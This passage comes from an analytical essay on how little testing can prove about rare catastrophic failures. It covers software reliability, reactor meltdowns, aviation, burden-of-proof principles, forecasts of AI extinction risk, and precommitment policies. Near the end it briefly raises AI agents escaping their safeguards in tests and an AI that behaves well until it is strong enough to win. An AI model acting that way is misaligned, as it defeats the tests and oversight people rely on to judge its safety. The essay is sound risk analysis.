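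The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli also considered whether programmers could shorten the wait by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If it kept improving at that pace, it would meet the standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli thought no experiment could confirm that for failures so rare.

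Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If testers start with no opinion about a program's failure rate and it then runs for *t* hours without failing, its chance of running for another *s* hours without failing is about *t*/(*t* + *s*). It therefore has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another million is only about one in a thousand.

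### Learning from failures

Reactors later provided a check on the kind of calculation Weinberg distrusted. In 1975 a study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated that the core of a light-water reactor, the most common type, would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1979 a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after such reactors had run for a total of only about 700 years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a melt that early was about 3%. Weinberg noted in *Science and Its Limits*, written in the mid-1980s, that the damaged reactor differed from those in the study. This could explain most of the discrepancy, though the explanation was offered only after the accident.

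He calculated that if 500 light-water reactors ran until 2000 without another core melt, people could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 3,000 per year. No light-water reactor core melted in that time, though the world never had quite that many reactors. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three cores melted within days. The rule of three assumes independent trials, and reactors side by side on the same coast were not independent.

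John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* that this problem is general. He says that even the most rigorous assessment of a reactor or a weapons system may contain errors that nobody can detect, because engineering tests and models have inherent limits. Engineers should therefore be unable to reach the near-perfect reliability that such machines need, yet they seem to have reached it with airliners.

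He says this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft, and investigators study every serious accident. In 1988, for example, part of the roof tore off an old Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the skin to open a small flap that would let the air out harmlessly, but many tiny cracks had joined up. Airlines then changed how they inspected ageing aircraft.

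This is much the same method that Andreessen recommends for AI. It made flying very safe, but only after many crashes, so it wouldn't suit a machine whose first serious failure could kill everyone. Aviation can also become less safe again. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, found this ominous because the cause was a simple, preventable error of a kind that rarely endangers a flight.

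### Who has to prove what

Claims of danger face the same difficulty as claims of safety. Suppose one engineer says that a machine fails once in 10,000 trials and another says that it never fails. The probability of 1,000 trials without a failure is about 0.905 if the first engineer is right and 1 if the second is. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.1 in favour of the second engineer, so neither has shown much. If the rules require one of them to prove their claim, that engineer will lose, so in practice whoever assigns the burden of proof often decides the dispute.

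Supporters of precaution place the burden of proof on whoever would run the dangerous test. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists and campaigners went further, saying that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Drug makers already bear it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, of the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety didn't satisfy her. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

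The case for this rule is stronger when the danger extends to everyone. The builders choose the risk and expect to profit from it, while most of the people who might die have no say. A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than an extinction, because people can still build the machine later.

But a drug company can meet its burden of proof with trials on a few thousand volunteers. If a government required the developers of a superintelligence to prove through trials that the risk of disaster was below 1 in 10,000, no honest developer could comply, so the requirement would amount to a ban. A ban can also do harm, for example when patients die of a disease that the superintelligence might have cured. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk.

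Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that bans companies from releasing publicly downloadable AI models asks many people to give up something valuable. It owes them an explanation, and citing experts who put the existential risk at 10% does not provide one.

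This is a good principle, but it also counts against the builders. Someone who switches on a superintelligence because they believe it is safe exposes everyone to the consequences, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor treat building as the default and restriction as what needs defending. The law treats most new products the same way. This is easy to defend when a faulty product harms a few customers and the maker can pay for the damage, but much harder when a fault could kill people who never bought the product and leave nobody to compensate.

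### The case against acting on the numbers

People who want governments to act on AI risk usually cite a probability of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating that probability. Car insurers estimate risks by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Unlike for a car accident or an asteroid impact, there are no similar past cases or reliable theory from which to estimate the risk of extinction by AI, so forecasters rely only on their own judgement.

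Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In late 2022, before the release of GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", who had good records on other questions. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. By the end, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

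Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating rare dangers from their record on other questions. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to make roughly 100 million forecasts before the better one reliably came out ahead under a common scoring rule.

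That goes too far. The number is so large partly because most of the questions in the example aren't about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is already evidence, by the rule of three, that the forecaster's estimates are too high. But it would show only that the forecaster exaggerates risks such as bank failures or dam collapses, and someone who judges those well may still know nothing about superintelligence.

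Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to choose to study its risks. Another reason is that one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, but almost no penalty to one who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. They concede that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those aside because they think only people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers.

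Another worry is that people could use any imagined disaster to justify spending resources on preventing it. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Anyone can invent a disaster like the deadly borehole, and no experiment can show that its probability is below one in a million. The figures grow if the calculation includes people who might live in the future. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) report a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves the Earth. On that estimate, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives in expectation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

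Reacting to a feared disaster can also create a new danger, which Cremer and Kemp call response risk. In 1939, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb urged the United States to start work on its own. Germany never came close to building one, but the American project produced the first nuclear weapons, and today's arsenals could cause a nuclear winter.

This is a strong case against multiplying a figure such as 3% by the number of people alive and using the result to decide what governments should spend. It doesn't support step 6, because if nobody knows the probability of disaster, nobody knows that it is small. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and they promise to argue for this later. A commenter asks how they can be confident about that if such risks are so hard to estimate.

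### Ranking hypotheses by their tested links

A government can deal with the inventor of disasters by ranking hypotheses according to how well their testable links have held up, without estimating any probability of extinction. Asteroid impact would come near the top, because scientists have good evidence for every link. Nuclear winter would come lower because of doubts about how cities burn. The superintelligence hypothesis has some support for its links about goals and safeguards, but almost none for its last two. A bomb that ignites the whole atmosphere would be near the bottom, because physicists have ruled it out. The borehole would get no money until its inventor named something people could check.

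This would screen out most invented disasters, because inventing one is easier than passing a test. Advocates could try to cheat by adding links that nobody doubts. The inventor of the borehole disaster might claim two successes because drills exist and deep rock is hot. A link should therefore count only if the hypothesis makes the result more probable than rival hypotheses do.

More seriously, such a ranking measures how much evidence people have collected, so a real danger may rank low because nobody has studied it. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie thinks the way science rewards people makes this likely. He distinguishes cold searches, in which researchers work through ideas close to those they already hold, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. For example, most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9, but someone making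 a hot search might also try 11, which fits if the rule is 1 followed by the odd primes.

Cold searches are efficient in a well-understood field. Threats to the whole species are mostly unprecedented and complex, and they involve several disciplines, so Currie thinks researchers need hot searches to study them. But the incentives in science now favour cold searches. A young researcher who needs several publications before the next job application will sensibly choose a question that reviewers recognise and that a small experiment can answer.

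This suggests a reply to Andreessen, who looked for testable hypotheses in 2023 and found none. Within about two years, researchers had published several tests of models' goals and of the safeguards around them, so the earlier lack of tests partly reflected what researchers had been working on.

Currie explains that a community of cautious researchers can explore widely if they start from very different ideas, or if they don't see all of each other's results. Such independence might also help with forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that later forecasters will anchor on the medians from the 2022 tournament, adjust them only slightly, and so appear to agree. Separate groups that had not seen those medians would provide better evidence.

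Researchers could also use the existing methods better. In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ways of estimating such risks, including extrapolation from smaller disasters, fault trees like the ones engineers draw for reactors, computer models and surveys of experts. They found no single best method, but they complained that people who study existential risk often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones are available. A critic can at least dispute a fault tree one branch at a time, whereas a survey that reports only a median leaves nothing to check.

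### Measures that pay off across rival views

Even Narayanan and Kapoor favour some government action. They support policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk from AI and would help even if that risk were negligible.

Weinberg described a success of this kind. While experts argued about the effects of low doses of radiation, engineers designed reactors that released a hundredth or less of what the original standard allowed. The dose was then so low that the answer mattered much less, and an experiment with 8 billion mice was unnecessary.

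Disagreement about a probability matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose a disaster would cost *L*, and a measure that costs *c* would remove a fraction *r* of the risk. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is above

*c* / (*rL*).

Suppose the loss is 10,000 units and the measure removes a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs 1 unit, the threshold is 0.1%, so the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and the median expert, at 3%, should both support it. If it costs 20 units, the threshold is 2%, and only the median expert should support it. The quarter of superforecasters with estimates near zero might reject it at either cost.

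*r* is usually a guess as well. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that a probability of doom doesn't show how much a policy would reduce it. Companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what the risk would be without any safety work.

Measures with other benefits avoid much of this difficulty. Better isolation of AI agents during tests might have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so people can support it without taking a view on extinction. Food stores would help after a nuclear war, a giant eruption or an asteroid impact, and also after an ordinary bad harvest.

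The commenter who said that uncertainty cuts both ways adds that policies should also help if the risk is *high*, a condition Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. Measures that everyone can accept may be too weak to meet it. If MIRI is right, better isolation only delays the disaster, and nothing short of a worldwide halt would prevent it. A halt would be so expensive that the probability of disaster needed to justify it probably falls within the range people disagree about. Governments can't avoid deciding whether to impose a halt by choosing cheaper measures. If they wait for better evidence while companies keep building, they in effect put the burden of proof on the people who want to stop.

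Decision-makers could tie their choices to evidence by agreeing beforehand which results would justify expensive restrictions. Before anyone measures how much water seeps through a dam, its owners might promise to lower the reservoir if the seepage exceeds a certain amount. Governments could similarly agree to limit the training of more capable AI if each new generation escaped its safeguards more often or did more damage, and to relax the limits if the record improved. Optimists and pessimists would both have to say in advance what would change their minds.

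Such an agreement would work only for dangers that give some warning. It would not protect against an AI that behaved well in every test until it was strong enough to win. Governments would still have to decide whether to accept that risk or give up the benefits of building the AI, without a measurement that showed when to stop.
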